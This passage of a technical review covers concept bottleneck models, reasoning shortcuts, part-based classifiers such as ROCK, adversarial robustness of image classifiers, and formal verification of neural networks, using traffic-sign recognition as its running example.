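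*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out that the earlier failures came from data that gave every image in a class the same list of concepts, and proposes testing models on concepts that people have labelled image by image. The results for the everyday scenes partly fit this explanation. Each scene is labelled for whether it contains a bowl, a spoon and so on, and the gap in the table is wider than for the birds, but the detectors still reacted to unrelated regions.

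Even the detectors for simple shapes failed a harsher test, in which Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging changes outside a concept's region. These changes could move a seven-layer detector's score from one end of the scale to the other, though their size was not limited, so the pictures may have looked very strange. After adversarial training, scores could still shift by 0.6 to 0.9. More varied training data helped against ordinary changes, which supports training on unusual combinations such as Dankworth and colleagues' blue stop sign. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) instead changes the design so that each concept prediction comes from a relevant region.

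### Concepts that satisfy every rule but mean something else

Leakage and poor locality can occur even when engineers label every concept. If they label only the final answers, a network may attach the wrong meaning to a concept altogether. The car that reported "red light" for pedestrians had learned such a reasoning shortcut. Arithmetic shows more exactly when these shortcuts exist.

Suppose a network reads handwritten digits one at a time and a fixed rule adds two readings. Engineers train the network only on the sums, using pairs of a 2 and a 3, which make 5, and pairs of a 2 and a 4, which make 6. If the network reads every 2 as some number a, it gets both sums right as long as it reads every 3 as 5 − a and every 4 as 6 − a. Any whole number from 0 to 5 works for a, but only 2 is correct. With a = 3, for example, the network reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3.

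These six networks give the same answers on the training sums, but they differ on a new example, a 3 with a 4, where the answer is 11 − 2a, which is 7 only if a is 2. Adding a pair of 2s, with the answer 4, to the training data would have forced a to be 2 and removed every shortcut.

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) defines shortcuts in general form. Let β be the rule that turns concepts into an answer, and let α be a relabelling of the concepts c. A shortcut exists if some unintended α leaves the answer unchanged on the training examples, so that β(α(c)) = β(c). To rule out shortcuts, engineers have to show that no unintended relabelling does this.

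Marconato and colleagues identify four things that decide whether they can:

- **The rule.** "Stop for a pedestrian or a red light" treats the two concepts alike, so swapping them changes nothing.
- **The training examples.** The extra pair of 2s removed the ambiguity in the sums.
- **The networks that training can produce.** A network that sees both digits together could report the left one as the right one and still get every sum correct. Reading them one at a time prevents this.
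- **The training objective.** Engineers can reward something besides correct answers, such as being able to reconstruct the image from the concepts.

Labelling the concepts directly is the obvious remedy but is expensive. Checking a task for shortcuts in advance is possible but can be slow. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is quick to confirm once found, but no known method quickly rules out all shortcuts for every task. The problem gets worse when the network also learns the rule. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) studies this case, in which a detector could swap two concepts and the learned rule could swap them back.

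If engineers can't remove the ambiguity, they can at least make the system report it. In the sums example, the network should give the six possible readings of a 2 equal probability. Common designs that predict each concept separately pick one reading without any evidence for it.

### What a successful correction proves

A person can intervene on a model by correcting one of its concept scores. This seems to offer a practical test of whether the model uses its concepts properly, since the correction should improve the decision if it does.

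With leakage, correcting a concept score can make the label wrong. In the dog photograph, the correct value for fur is 1. If a person replaces the 0.62 with 1 and leaves the tail at 0.71, fur has the higher score and the label changes from "dog" to "cat". In experiments by Havasi and colleagues, corrections improved the independently trained models and those whose concept scores were only zeros and ones. Corrections quickly lowered accuracy in the jointly trained models and also lowered it in the sequentially trained ones.

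Espinosa Zarlenga's extra training step was meant to solve this by making the model accurate after a person has corrected every concept. But a person who oversees a model with a hundred concepts will usually correct only a few. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) found that the step reduces the harm from correcting every concept but does not reliably prevent harm from correcting only some.

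They also prove that corrections can do unlimited damage in models that come arbitrarily close to the conditions Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for harmless leakage. For example, suppose the part rule also receives an unnamed number that is 1 whenever the detector is wrong about a sign's border. The rule can learn to reverse the reported border in those cases. If a person then corrects the border, the unnamed number stays at 1, and the rule reverses the correct entry. The proof covers the worst case, not how often this happens. Verghese and colleagues propose penalising the model during training whenever one more correction makes its labels worse, and report that this, combined with the earlier step, greatly reduced the harm without making the model less accurate.

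If each correction improves the labels, the part rule is using the corrected entries in roughly the right way. But a correction overwrites the detector's own scores, so the improvement doesn't show how the detector arrived at them, and a detector that infers tail colour from the head would still pass this test.

In one of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, training repeatedly overwrote 22 units inside an ordinary bird classifier with the true values of 22 concepts and rewarded the classifier for then naming the right species. It never rewarded the units for predicting the concepts themselves. Correcting those units in the finished network still improved its species labels. The units partly matched their concepts, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against about 0.94 for models trained to predict concepts. Engineers who tested only the corrections could have mistaken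 the network for a proper concept bottleneck.

### Labels from vision-language models

Labelling every training image by hand is too expensive for most projects, so researchers increasingly have other models label the concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a typical design, in which a language model writes the list of concepts and CLIP or a similar model labels the images. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a variant, VLG-CBM, that uses object detectors to tie the concepts to things in the image.

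Automatic labels can raise accuracy without making the concepts more trustworthy. Raman and colleagues tested a model with automatically labelled concepts on the birds, and it named 74.6% of the species correctly, compared with 67.1% for their basic model. But its concept scores moved by 0.053 when the researchers covered the relevant part and by 0.052 when they covered an unrelated one, so the scores were steadier without being more specific to the part.

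Newer measures cover the concepts as well as the label. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance* proposes counting a test image as a success only if the label is right and the concepts behind it meet three quality criteria. This is stricter than accuracy alone, but a sensible concept can still be absent from the photograph.

The labelling model's mistakes are another risk. Vision-language models often reported the engines that Guo and colleagues had removed, so a detector trained on such labels may report an engine on every aeroplane. If engineers also test the detector against labels from the same model, the test will count those reports as correct. They can reduce this risk by paying people to label a smaller test set and using automatic labels only for training.

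## Whether part-based classifiers are harder to fool

Images altered to fool neural networks rarely fool people. Some researchers suspect this is because people recognise objects by their parts, and have built part-based classifiers to test whether machines gain the same resistance. This resistance also matters for part-based checks, because engineers can't rely on a part detector's output if an attacker can easily change it.

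### How ROCK scores an object

*Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a classifier called ROCK, based on Biederman's theory. Its part detector, a segmentation network, outlines parts by dividing the photograph into a grid of 28 by 28 cells and giving each cell a probability for every part and for the background. "Bird head" and "cat head" are separate parts.

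The part rule then scores each kind of object in turn. For "bird", it works like this:

1. It ignores the parts of all other objects. A cell counts as background if the background is at least as probable as all the bird parts combined. Otherwise the cell gets the most probable bird part.
2. For each part, it keeps only the largest connected region, because segmentation usually leaves some stray patches.
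3. It checks which parts touch. Each object has a short list of linkage rules based on common sense, such as "head joined to torso". A rule matches if the two regions together form one connected region.
4. It gives each matching rule a confidence by adding up the part probabilities of all the cells in the two regions. Large, clearly recognised parts therefore count most.
5. It averages the confidences, weighting each rule by how often that link appears in the training photographs. A rule that fails counts as zero.

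The score is Σ(N · m · P) / ΣN, where N is the number of times the link appears in training, m is 1 if the rule matches and 0 if it fails, and P is the confidence. The table shows invented values for one photograph.

| Object | Linkage rule | Times seen in training | Matches? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Head and torso | 900 | Yes | 40 |
| Bird | Torso and wing | 300 | No | – |
| Cat | Head and torso | 800 | Yes | 10 |
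| Cat | Torso and tail | 200 | Yes | 5 |

The bird's score is (900 × 40 + 300 × 0) / 1,200 = 30, and the cat's is (800 × 10 + 200 × 5) / 1,000 = 9. ROCK outputs "bird", even though both of the cat's rules matched and only one of the bird's did.

Both an engineer and an attacker can follow every step of this calculation. If a small change to the image made the network label a thin strip of the bird's neck as background, the head and torso would no longer touch. The bird's score would fall from 30 to 0, and the classifier would choose "cat", which scores 9.

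The linkage rules also do less to tell objects apart than the example suggests. In the largest test, ROCK had to distinguish 125 kinds of object, but the researchers wrote rules for only eight groups, such as birds and four-legged animals. Four-legged animals all share the same rules, so ROCK can tell them apart only by the names the segmentation network gives their parts.

### Attacks on ROCK

An attacker who has no access to a system can make adversarial examples for a different network and hope they also fool the system. Li and colleagues tested this on the 125 kinds of object, changing each colour value by at most 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. Images made to fool a standard network reduced the accuracy of two other ordinary networks to 9% and 12%, and ROCK's to 34%. When the images were made to fool a classifier built on almost the same network as ROCK's detector, the accuracies were 13%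 and 17% for the ordinary networks and 22% for ROCK. Some of ROCK's resistance therefore seems to come from being unlike the network the attacker used.

Attackers who know how a system works usually calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the score, then shift every pixel in the most damaging direction. This doesn't work directly on ROCK because a linkage rule either matches or fails, which makes that step non-differentiable. A tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves the result the same, so the calculation doesn't show which way to shift it.

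The researchers designed five adaptive attacks to get around this. Four aim to make the segmentation network output any wrong parts, the parts from another photograph, only background, or a random part in each cell so that no coherent region forms. The fifth skips the matching step and attacks the rest of the score, including the weights. The table gives ROCK's accuracy under whichever of the five lowered it most, next to the range for three ordinary networks under a standard attack.

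| Test | Largest change to a colour value | Ordinary networks | ROCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object | None | 80.0–81.7% | 80.7% |
| 10 kinds of object | 1 | 2.7–5.4% | 28.2% |
| 10 kinds of object | 2 | 0.0% | 8.6% |
| 125 kinds of object | None | 62.1–66.3% | 66.7% |
| 125 kinds of object | 0.5 | 20.2–23.1% | 31.3% |
| 125 kinds of object | 1 | 3.2–5.4% | 10.7% |

ROCK did better than the ordinary networks under every attack, but it was still easy to fool. A change of 1 in 255, which nobody would notice, reduced its accuracy on the larger test from 66.7% to 10.7%. Adversarial training made all the networks more resistant. With the strongest training method, ROCK got 17.3% of the images right under changes of up to 8 in 255, compared with 9.7% to 14.2% for the ordinary networks.

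The later PartImageNet++ paper by Li and colleagues, which shares two authors with the ROCK paper, warns that the non-differentiable step could have led even these figures to overstate ROCK's robustness. Attack results show only how well a system withstands the attacks that researchers tried. After adversarial training, ROCK kept an accuracy of at least 42.7% on the ten kinds of object under the four attacks on the segmentation network, but the fifth attack lowered it to 32.6%. Without the fifth attack, ROCK's lowest accuracy would have appeared ten points higher. A sixth attack might lower the figure again, and only a proof could rule that out.

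The ROCK paper also reports attacks that need no such calculation and instead query the system thousands of times. One of these left ROCK with an accuracy of 52.3% on the ten kinds of object, compared with about 10% for the ordinary networks. This result does little to answer the objection, because the attack was much weaker against ROCK than the adaptive ones. It needed changes of up to 8 to reduce accuracy to 52.3%, whereas the adaptive attacks reduced it to 8.6% with changes of up to 2.

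The objection matters most for the linkage rules. On the 125 kinds of object, with changes of up to 0.5, a version of the system that outlined only whole objects got 24.9% right. Outlining parts without any rules raised this to 27.9%, and adding the weighted rules raised it to 31.3%. The rules thus account for about half of the improvement, but that half is less certain because the rules block the usual attack. They also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about three points.

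### A part model that standard attacks can reach

In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by building a model with no yes-or-no steps. A segmentation network produces a map of where each part is, and a tiny neural network classifies the object from these maps alone. In one version, the tiny network receives each map shrunk to a 4-by-4 grid. In another, it receives five numbers for each part: how strongly the part registers, the two coordinates of its centre, and its spread in height and width.

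The researchers trained both networks together to minimise

(1 − c) · L_class + c · L_parts

where L_class measures the error in the label, L_parts measures the error in the maps, and c sets how much the maps count. This resembles the joint training of a concept bottleneck with exact scores, so the maps may be prone to leakage.

The tests used three collections of photographs with labelled parts. In the first, the model had to sort objects into 11 broad groups, such as birds and reptiles. In the second, taken from street scenes, it had to tell people from vehicles. The third had five kinds of object, including cats and aeroplanes. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard set, and could make changes of up to 8. The table compares the shrunken-map version with an ordinary network of similar size. Both had adversarial training.

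| Test | Ordinary network, unaltered images | Ordinary network, attacked | Part model, unaltered images | Part model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 groups | 74.7% | 37.7% | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| People or vehicles | 79.5% | 68.4% | 94.8% | 70.2% |
| Five kinds of object | 47.1% | 37.8% | 49.6% | 38.5% |

At about equal robustness, the part model was up to 15 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images. The researchers also used a training method that can trade accuracy for robustness. When they matched the networks on accuracy instead, the same version of the part model's robust accuracy was 10 to 17 points higher.

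These results are more convincing than ROCK's, because standard attacks can work on every step of the model. When the researchers allowed changes of up to 32, the model's accuracy on the 11 groups fell to about 1%, as it should if nothing is blocking the attack. They also tried attacking the part maps first and then the label, but this never did better than AutoAttack.

The part structure gave no protection without adversarial training. A part model with ordinary training correctly classified 95.2% of the unaltered images in the 11 groups and 0.0% of the attacked ones. The ordinary network also scored 0.0% on the attacked images.

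The parts themselves may also have contributed little. When the researchers trained the same model without part labels, it scored 76.9% on unaltered images and 39.6% under attack. Adding part labels raised accuracy on unaltered images to 85.6% and left accuracy under attack almost unchanged. This is still an improvement, since extra accuracy can be traded for robustness. But training on outlines of whole objects gave most of the same benefit, with 83.5% on unaltered images and 39.2% under attack. The arrangement of parts, on which Biederman's theory depends, hardly mattered, since a version that ignored where the parts were was only slightly less accurate.

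Detailed labels of many kinds, not just part labels, may make a classifier harder to fool. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes how a single unit in a network can come to encode several features at once, which lets an attacker build an adversarial example by combining features. Its theory and experiments suggest that finer-grained labels make classification more robust.

### Part labels on all of ImageNet

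Until PartImageNet++, nobody had enough part labels to try this on the whole of ImageNet. Li and colleagues trained a segmentation network on their 100,000 hand-labelled images and used it to label the parts in ImageNet's more than one million other training images. They then added small layers to an ordinary classifier that had to outline the parts at three levels of detail during training, which pushed the classifier to learn features useful for finding parts. They removed these layers after training, so the finished network outputs only a label.

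They compared this network with a two-stage part model, like Sitawarin and colleagues', and with the same classifier trained without part labels. All three had adversarial training.

| Network | Size in use (million settings) | Unaltered images | Changes of up to 4 | Changes of up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.6 | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Two-stage part model | 60.9 | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |
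| Trained with part labels | 25.6 | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |

On this harder test, the large gains seen on the smaller collections shrank to a percentage point or less. With 10,000 test images, each figure for changes of up to 4 has a margin of error of about one point, so chance could explain some of the difference. But the network trained with part labels also did better under two other kinds of attack, which suggests a small real advantage.

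Other choices, such as how a network is trained, affect robustness more than using parts does. The researchers' ordinary network was already 1.5 points more robust than the best of five earlier networks of the same basic design, mainly because of better training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 30 robust ImageNet models whose accuracy under changes of up to 4 ranges from about 26% to 64% and averages 46.7%. On unaltered images, these models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than models of the same design without adversarial training.

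The quality of the part labels matters too. When Li and colleagues used only the hand-labelled images for the part training, robust accuracy fell to 33.0%, five points below the network with no part labels. They suspect that the network overfitted to those images.

Learning about parts made the most robust of the three networks slightly harder to fool. But that network doesn't output any parts, so its decisions are no easier to verify than an ordinary classifier's.

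An experiment with ROCK supports the same conclusion. For 45 kinds of object, a version of ROCK replaced the hand-labelled parts with regions that a program had found without any part labels. These regions had no clear meaning, so nobody could write common-sense rules for them. Instead, a link became a rule if it appeared in 90% of an object's training images. This version still kept most of ROCK's robustness. Under changes of up to 1, it got 19.6% right, compared with 22.6% for ROCK with real parts and 6.5% to 8.0% for ordinary networks.

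Robustness and checkability are therefore separate gains. Sitawarin and colleagues' model without adversarial training is the opposite case. It outlines named parts that anyone can inspect, but it fails on every attacked image. A safety case would need separate evidence for each property.

### Bad weather, misleading textures and human errors

Most cars will encounter fog more often than deliberate attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues tested their models on 15 kinds of image damage, including blur, noise and artificial weather, and on objects with the wrong background or surface texture. They trained ten networks of each type using ordinary training, and with that many networks the differences between types are unlikely to be due to chance.

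| Test | Ordinary network | Part model (five numbers per part) |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged images | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| Wrong background | 58.6% | 65.1% |
| Wrong texture | 40.6% | 45.7% |

ROCK was also slightly more accurate than ordinary networks on damaged images, averaging 40.4% on the 125 kinds of object against their 35.8% to 38.8%. But adversarial training reduced its average to 30.6%, and its accuracy in artificial fog fell from 32.7% to 3.1%. Adversarial training affected the ordinary networks in much the same way. Engineers who use it to protect a car from altered signs could therefore make the car worse at recognising things in fog, unless they test for both.

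In another experiment, the ROCK researchers gave pictures of people the texture of a dog and had networks classify each picture as a person or a dog. ROCK labelled 45.9% of them by shape, as people do, compared with 22.8% for an ordinary network. It still labelled most of them "dog".

If part labels made networks recognise objects more as people do, the networks should also make more of the mistakes people make. Li and colleagues measured this with a score that is 0 when a network and a person share no more errors than expected by chance, and 1 when their errors match perfectly. An ordinary network scored 0.195. Part labels alone raised the score to 0.204, adversarial training alone to 0.252, and both together to 0.261. Most of the increase came from adversarial training, though the researchers see the results as support for the idea that people recognise objects by their parts.

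### Capsule networks

Capsule networks are another way to build parts into a classifier. Each capsule is a small group of units that represents a feature and properties such as its position and angle, and the capsules vote on what the whole object is.

Studies disagree about whether capsule networks are harder to fool. Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023), in *RobCaps*, found that they resisted attacks better than a conventional network of similar size, but *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) found them just as easy to fool. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, left attacks out of their experiments because the published results did not allow a firm conclusion. In their tests on handwritten digits that had been shifted, rotated or stretched, a simple convolutional network got 94% right and the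 original capsule network got 79%. Capsules also have no names, so they would not give an engineer a readable list of parts.

### What an attack does to the reported parts

A part-based check needs both the class label and the reported parts to stay correct under attack. In Sitawarin and colleagues' adversarially trained models, the segmentation network labelled more than 80% of the pixels correctly in unaltered images and about 70% in attacked ones. Successful attacks usually left the outlines of the parts correct and changed only their names.

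This kind of failure is hard for a part rule to catch. If a dog's head and torso become a cat's head and torso, they are still joined in the right place, so ROCK's linkage rules would accept them. The attacks changed most of the object's pixels but not all of them, so a stricter rule could look for leftovers, such as a patch of dog on a cat, though an attacker who knew about that rule would try to change the rest.

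UnMask (Freitas and colleagues, 2020) extracts an object's parts and treats the image as an attack if they don't fit the label. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that its developers did not test it against an attacker who knew about the check. Related checks look for objects that don't belong together, such as a bus and a toothbrush. In *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2024) report that attackers have beaten these checks, but only by knowing what kind of data the system learned from and how the check defined a plausible scene. They think attackers would rarely know this in practice. But an attacker may need to learn very little to beat a short, readable part rule.

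The 70% figure may also be too optimistic, because those attacks targeted the label, not the parts. When the researchers attacked the segmentation network directly, its accuracy was 63% to 66% with adversarial training and below 10% without it. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) attacked several well-known robust segmentation networks more thoroughly than their developers had. Most were far easier to fool than reported, and different networks were often vulnerable to different attacks. Before relying on a part detector, engineers should therefore test it with several kinds of attack aimed directly at the parts and measure the recall that remains for each part.

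## Whether claims about parts can be proved

Engineers can prove a good deal about a part rule because its input is a short list. A part detector takes a photograph as input, and most proofs about networks that process photographs cover only small changes to the pixels. Researchers have tried several ways to extend these proofs to claims such as "there is a wheel here".

### What a proof about a network establishes

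Developers of verification tools have held a yearly competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that each problem consists of a network, a time limit, a condition on the input and a condition on the output. Typically, the input condition is that no pixel value differs from a given image by more than a small amount ε, and the output condition is that the label stays the same. The tool must prove that

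f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

or find an x′ for which this is false. For a part detector, the output condition might be that the score for "triangle" stays above 0.5. This would rule out any attack of that size on that photograph. It would not show that the report of a triangle was correct.

Some tools translate the network into equations and search for an input that violates the condition. They always get an answer if they have enough time. Others calculate a range that must contain every possible output, which is much faster, but the range may be too wide to settle the question. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 neural network verification competition, calculates ranges and splits a problem into smaller cases when the ranges are too wide. The competition gave tools 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, which makes sense given how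 dangerous a false proof could be.

Exact tools are slow even on tiny images. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) timed one called Marabou on a four-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. It took an average of 314 seconds per greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. The German sign recogniser's photographs contain about 190 times as many pixel values. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

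### Why a stop sign has no pixel definition

To prove that a detector recognises stop signs, an engineer would need an input condition that covers every image of a stop sign and no other image. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this condition would have to describe, in terms of pixels, every position, shape, angle and colour a stop sign could have. Anyone who could write this condition could use it as the detector instead of training a network. Faster verification tools therefore won't solve this problem.

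Splitting a stop sign into parts doesn't make claims about it provable, because an octagon in a photograph may be tilted, blurred or half covered in snow, and nobody has defined in terms of pixels what counts as an octagon under those conditions.

It is also hard to say which images a proof should cover. Most arrangements of pixels are meaningless noise, so a tool that considers all of them will often report failures on images that no camera would produce. When Xie and colleagues tested a property of digit classifiers in this way, the counterexamples mostly looked like noise. They then added an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce familiar images and does badly on unfamiliar ones, and considered only images it could reproduce well. The counterexamples looked much more like digits, but the result now depended on how well the autoencoder distinguished realistic images from unrealistic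 ones.

### Using one network to define a concept for another

Xie and colleagues propose replacing the missing definition with a second network, which they call a specification network. If f controls the car and g detects stop signs, the requirement becomes "whenever g outputs yes, f outputs decelerate". A tool can check this because it has access to every numerical setting in both networks. They recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different design, and suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply such networks as references.

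Xie and colleagues trained specification networks to detect ten kinds of German traffic sign, one network for each kind, in photographs reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. For every kind, their tool proved that the sign classifier gave the right label whenever the specification network detected the sign. The classifiers had three hidden layers of 12 units each, which is very small by current standards. The same test on handwritten digits produced a counterexample in every case except one, which ran out of time. Xie and colleagues think the sign classifiers passed because the images had such low resolution.

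Proving that f always brakes when g detects a stop sign shows that f can only fail to brake at stop signs that g misses. So if g detects 99% of stop signs, f brakes for at least 99% of them. A regulator could measure g's recall once, and manufacturers could then prove that their own networks do at least as well on the same kinds of photograph.

But somebody still has to measure g's recall, because if g never detected a stop sign, the requirement would be true for any f, even one that never braked. Engineers could check g against a third network, but then they would have to check that network too. This chain of checks ends only when someone compares a network's output with photographs that people have labelled.

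In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) define concepts using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. CLIP turns the picture and the phrase into lists of 512 numbers each. The strength of a concept in a picture is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. Each requirement compares the strengths of two concepts, as in "if the label is truck, wheels are more strongly present than ears".

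Analysing all of CLIP would be far too slow, so Mangal and colleagues trained a simple conversion from an ordinary classifier's internal features to CLIP's features. They could then check only the classifier's last layer and the conversion, without the image or the rest of the network. Each check took a few seconds at most. It covered a box of possible features, bounded by the lowest and highest values of each feature among a set of images, such as those the classifier had labelled as trucks.

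The requirements held only in small, box-shaped regions. Large boxes included many combinations of features that no real photograph would produce, and these often broke the requirements. Smaller boxes had fewer violations, but some of the boxes with none contained only a single combination of features.

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs depend on the quality of CLIP's concepts, which they tested by counting how often the expected comparisons held on labelled photographs. Converting the classifier's features for CLIP also introduces errors. In one example, the classifier labelled a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the photograph correctly, but classified the converted features as a ship. Concepts taken from those features would probably support the wrong label, so an engineer who compared the concepts with the label would not notice the error.

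### Carrying bounds from the parts to the decision

Manginas and colleagues ask whether a small change to the image could change the decision, and leave the meaning of the parts to be checked by testing. Their tool finds the range of possible scores for each part, then calculates what those ranges imply for the rule. The calculation uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with its lowest and highest possible values.

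A verification tool starts by calculating the range of values each unit in the detector can produce. Suppose a unit computes 4a − 2b from two pixels with brightnesses of 0.60 and 0.20, and each brightness can change by up to 0.01 in either direction. The lowest possible result is 4 × 0.59 − 2 × 0.21 = 1.94, and the highest is 4 × 0.61 − 2 × 0.19 = 2.06. The tool uses the ranges from each layer to calculate those for the next, until it has ranges for the part scores.

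Suppose a plausibility rule requires a sign to have a red border and to be either a triangle or a circle, but not both. If b, t and c are the probabilities of a border, a triangle and a circle, and the three are independent, the probability that the sign satisfies the rule is

P = b × [t(1 − c) + c(1 − t)]

The table shows the calculation for some invented part scores.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
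|---|---|---|
| Red border, b | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Triangle, t | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Circle, c | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Triangle only, t(1 − c) | 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.680 | 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912 |
| Circle only, c(1 − t) | 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 | 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.030 |
| Exactly one shape | 0.682 | 0.942 |
| Whole rule, P | 0.90 × 0.682 = 0.614 | 0.98 × 0.942 = 0.923 |

If the system accepts signs with a probability above 0.5, this proves that no permitted change to the image can make it reject this sign.

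The range is wider than it needs to be. The lowest value for "triangle only" assumes t is 0.80, while the lowest value for "circle only" assumes it is 0.96, and t can't be both. The true minimum is 0.639. A tool can find it by trying every combination of lowest and highest scores, since the extreme results always occur at one of them. Three parts have eight combinations, but 43 parts have trillions, and no known method is fast for every rule.

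The faster approach loses little accuracy in practice. Manginas and colleagues tested it and the exact approach on a system that reads several handwritten digits and adds them up. With two digits, both approaches proved that 90.6% of the answers would stay the same under small changes to the images. With five digits, the faster approach proved this for 76.7% of the answers and the exact approach for 78.3%. With larger changes to the images, the exact approach could not finish even one five-digit example in 72 hours.

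They also applied their method to 240-by-320-pixel dashcam images. One six-layer network reported red lights and cars stopped in front, and another chose whether to brake or accelerate. The rule required the car to brake if either was present. Each image took less than a tenth of a second, but the proofs covered only tiny changes.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Images with a proof |
|---|---|
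| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the scale of 0 to 255, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. Many attack experiments allow changes of 8 steps, about 30 times as large. The lack of a proof doesn't mean that someone could fool the networks, because the calculated ranges may be too wide. Manginas and colleagues expect much better results from networks trained to be easy to verify.

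Larger proofs would still not show whether the first network detects red lights correctly, because this rule compares the two networks only with each other. If the first network missed a red light and the second accelerated, the rule would be satisfied. Engineers would have to test separately how often the first network misses red lights.

### Guarantees for larger networks

*End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) divides the proof into two steps. The first shows a limit on how much a bounded change to the image can change each part's score. The second shows a limit on how much those score changes can change the probability of the final answer. The system's rules have weights, so breaking a rule makes an answer less likely but doesn't exclude it. For example, one detector might look for cats and another for animals, with a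 rule that every cat is an animal. An attacker who wanted the system to label a picture of a car as a cat would have to fool both detectors, or the rule would make "cat" less likely.

For the first step, Yang and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's output on one image with its average output on many noisy copies. When the output is a label, the system takes the most common answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, apply this to a whole system of detectors and rules. The answer cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

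R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers on noisy copies, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.5, p_A at 90% and p_B at 10%, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

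This method works on large networks because engineers only have to run the network many times, without analysing its internals. But they estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee is statistical. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies to reach 99.9% confidence.

The paper's largest image test used 224-by-224-pixel photographs of 50 kinds of animal and 1,590 rules, such as "raccoons are furry". The table gives the share of 500 photographs for which a system gave the right answer with a guarantee of the stated size. Each figure is the best result from three noise levels.

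| Guaranteed size of change | Best system without rules | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.2% | 96.6% |
| 1 | 56.8% | 78.2% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 61.8% |

These gains are large, and one of the systems without rules also learned the animals' attributes. On German road signs, however, the rules raised the figure only from 83.3% to 84.4%, for changes of up to 0.4.

A change of 2, spread evenly over a photograph of this size, alters each colour value by about 1.3 steps out of 255. With a change of the same size, an attacker could instead switch only four colour values from their minimum to their maximum. A sticker on a road sign would usually change the image far more than that, so the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

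The guarantee also covers only the name of the animal, not the reported attributes. CARE also uses a trained network to approximate the weighted rules, because calculating their effect exactly would take too long. An engineer therefore can't tell exactly what the system will do by reading the rules.

An earlier road-sign system offers a guarantee about average accuracy. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, combine a main classifier with weaker detectors for shapes and symbols. Some of these look for evidence sufficient to identify a sign, and others for features the sign must have. In a simplified case with n detectors of each kind, they prove that

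accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

where α is how often a detector gives its evidence when it should, and ε is how often it does so when it shouldn't. With five detectors of each kind, α at 0.8 and ε at 0.2, accuracy is at least 97.3%, even if the main classifier is wrong on every attacked image.

The proof assumes that the detectors make independent errors given the true sign and whether an attack is present. A shared cause of error, such as fog, would break that assumption. Engineers also have to measure α and ε under attack, and a new kind of attack could change both. In Gürel and colleagues' tests, the system raised accuracy on physically altered stop signs from 5% to 87.5%, but the attacks that used full knowledge of a network targeted only the main classifier.

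### Checks and explanations for a single image

Schwalbe's checks look for concepts such as eyes inside an object-detection network, and they run on each image as it arrives. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In one common version, the truth of "if A, then B" is the smaller of 1 and 1 − A + B. If a concept model gives "eyes" a score of 0.9 and the main network gives "obstacle" a score of 0.2, the rule that eyes belong to an obstacle is only 0.3 true, so a monitor could raise an alarm.

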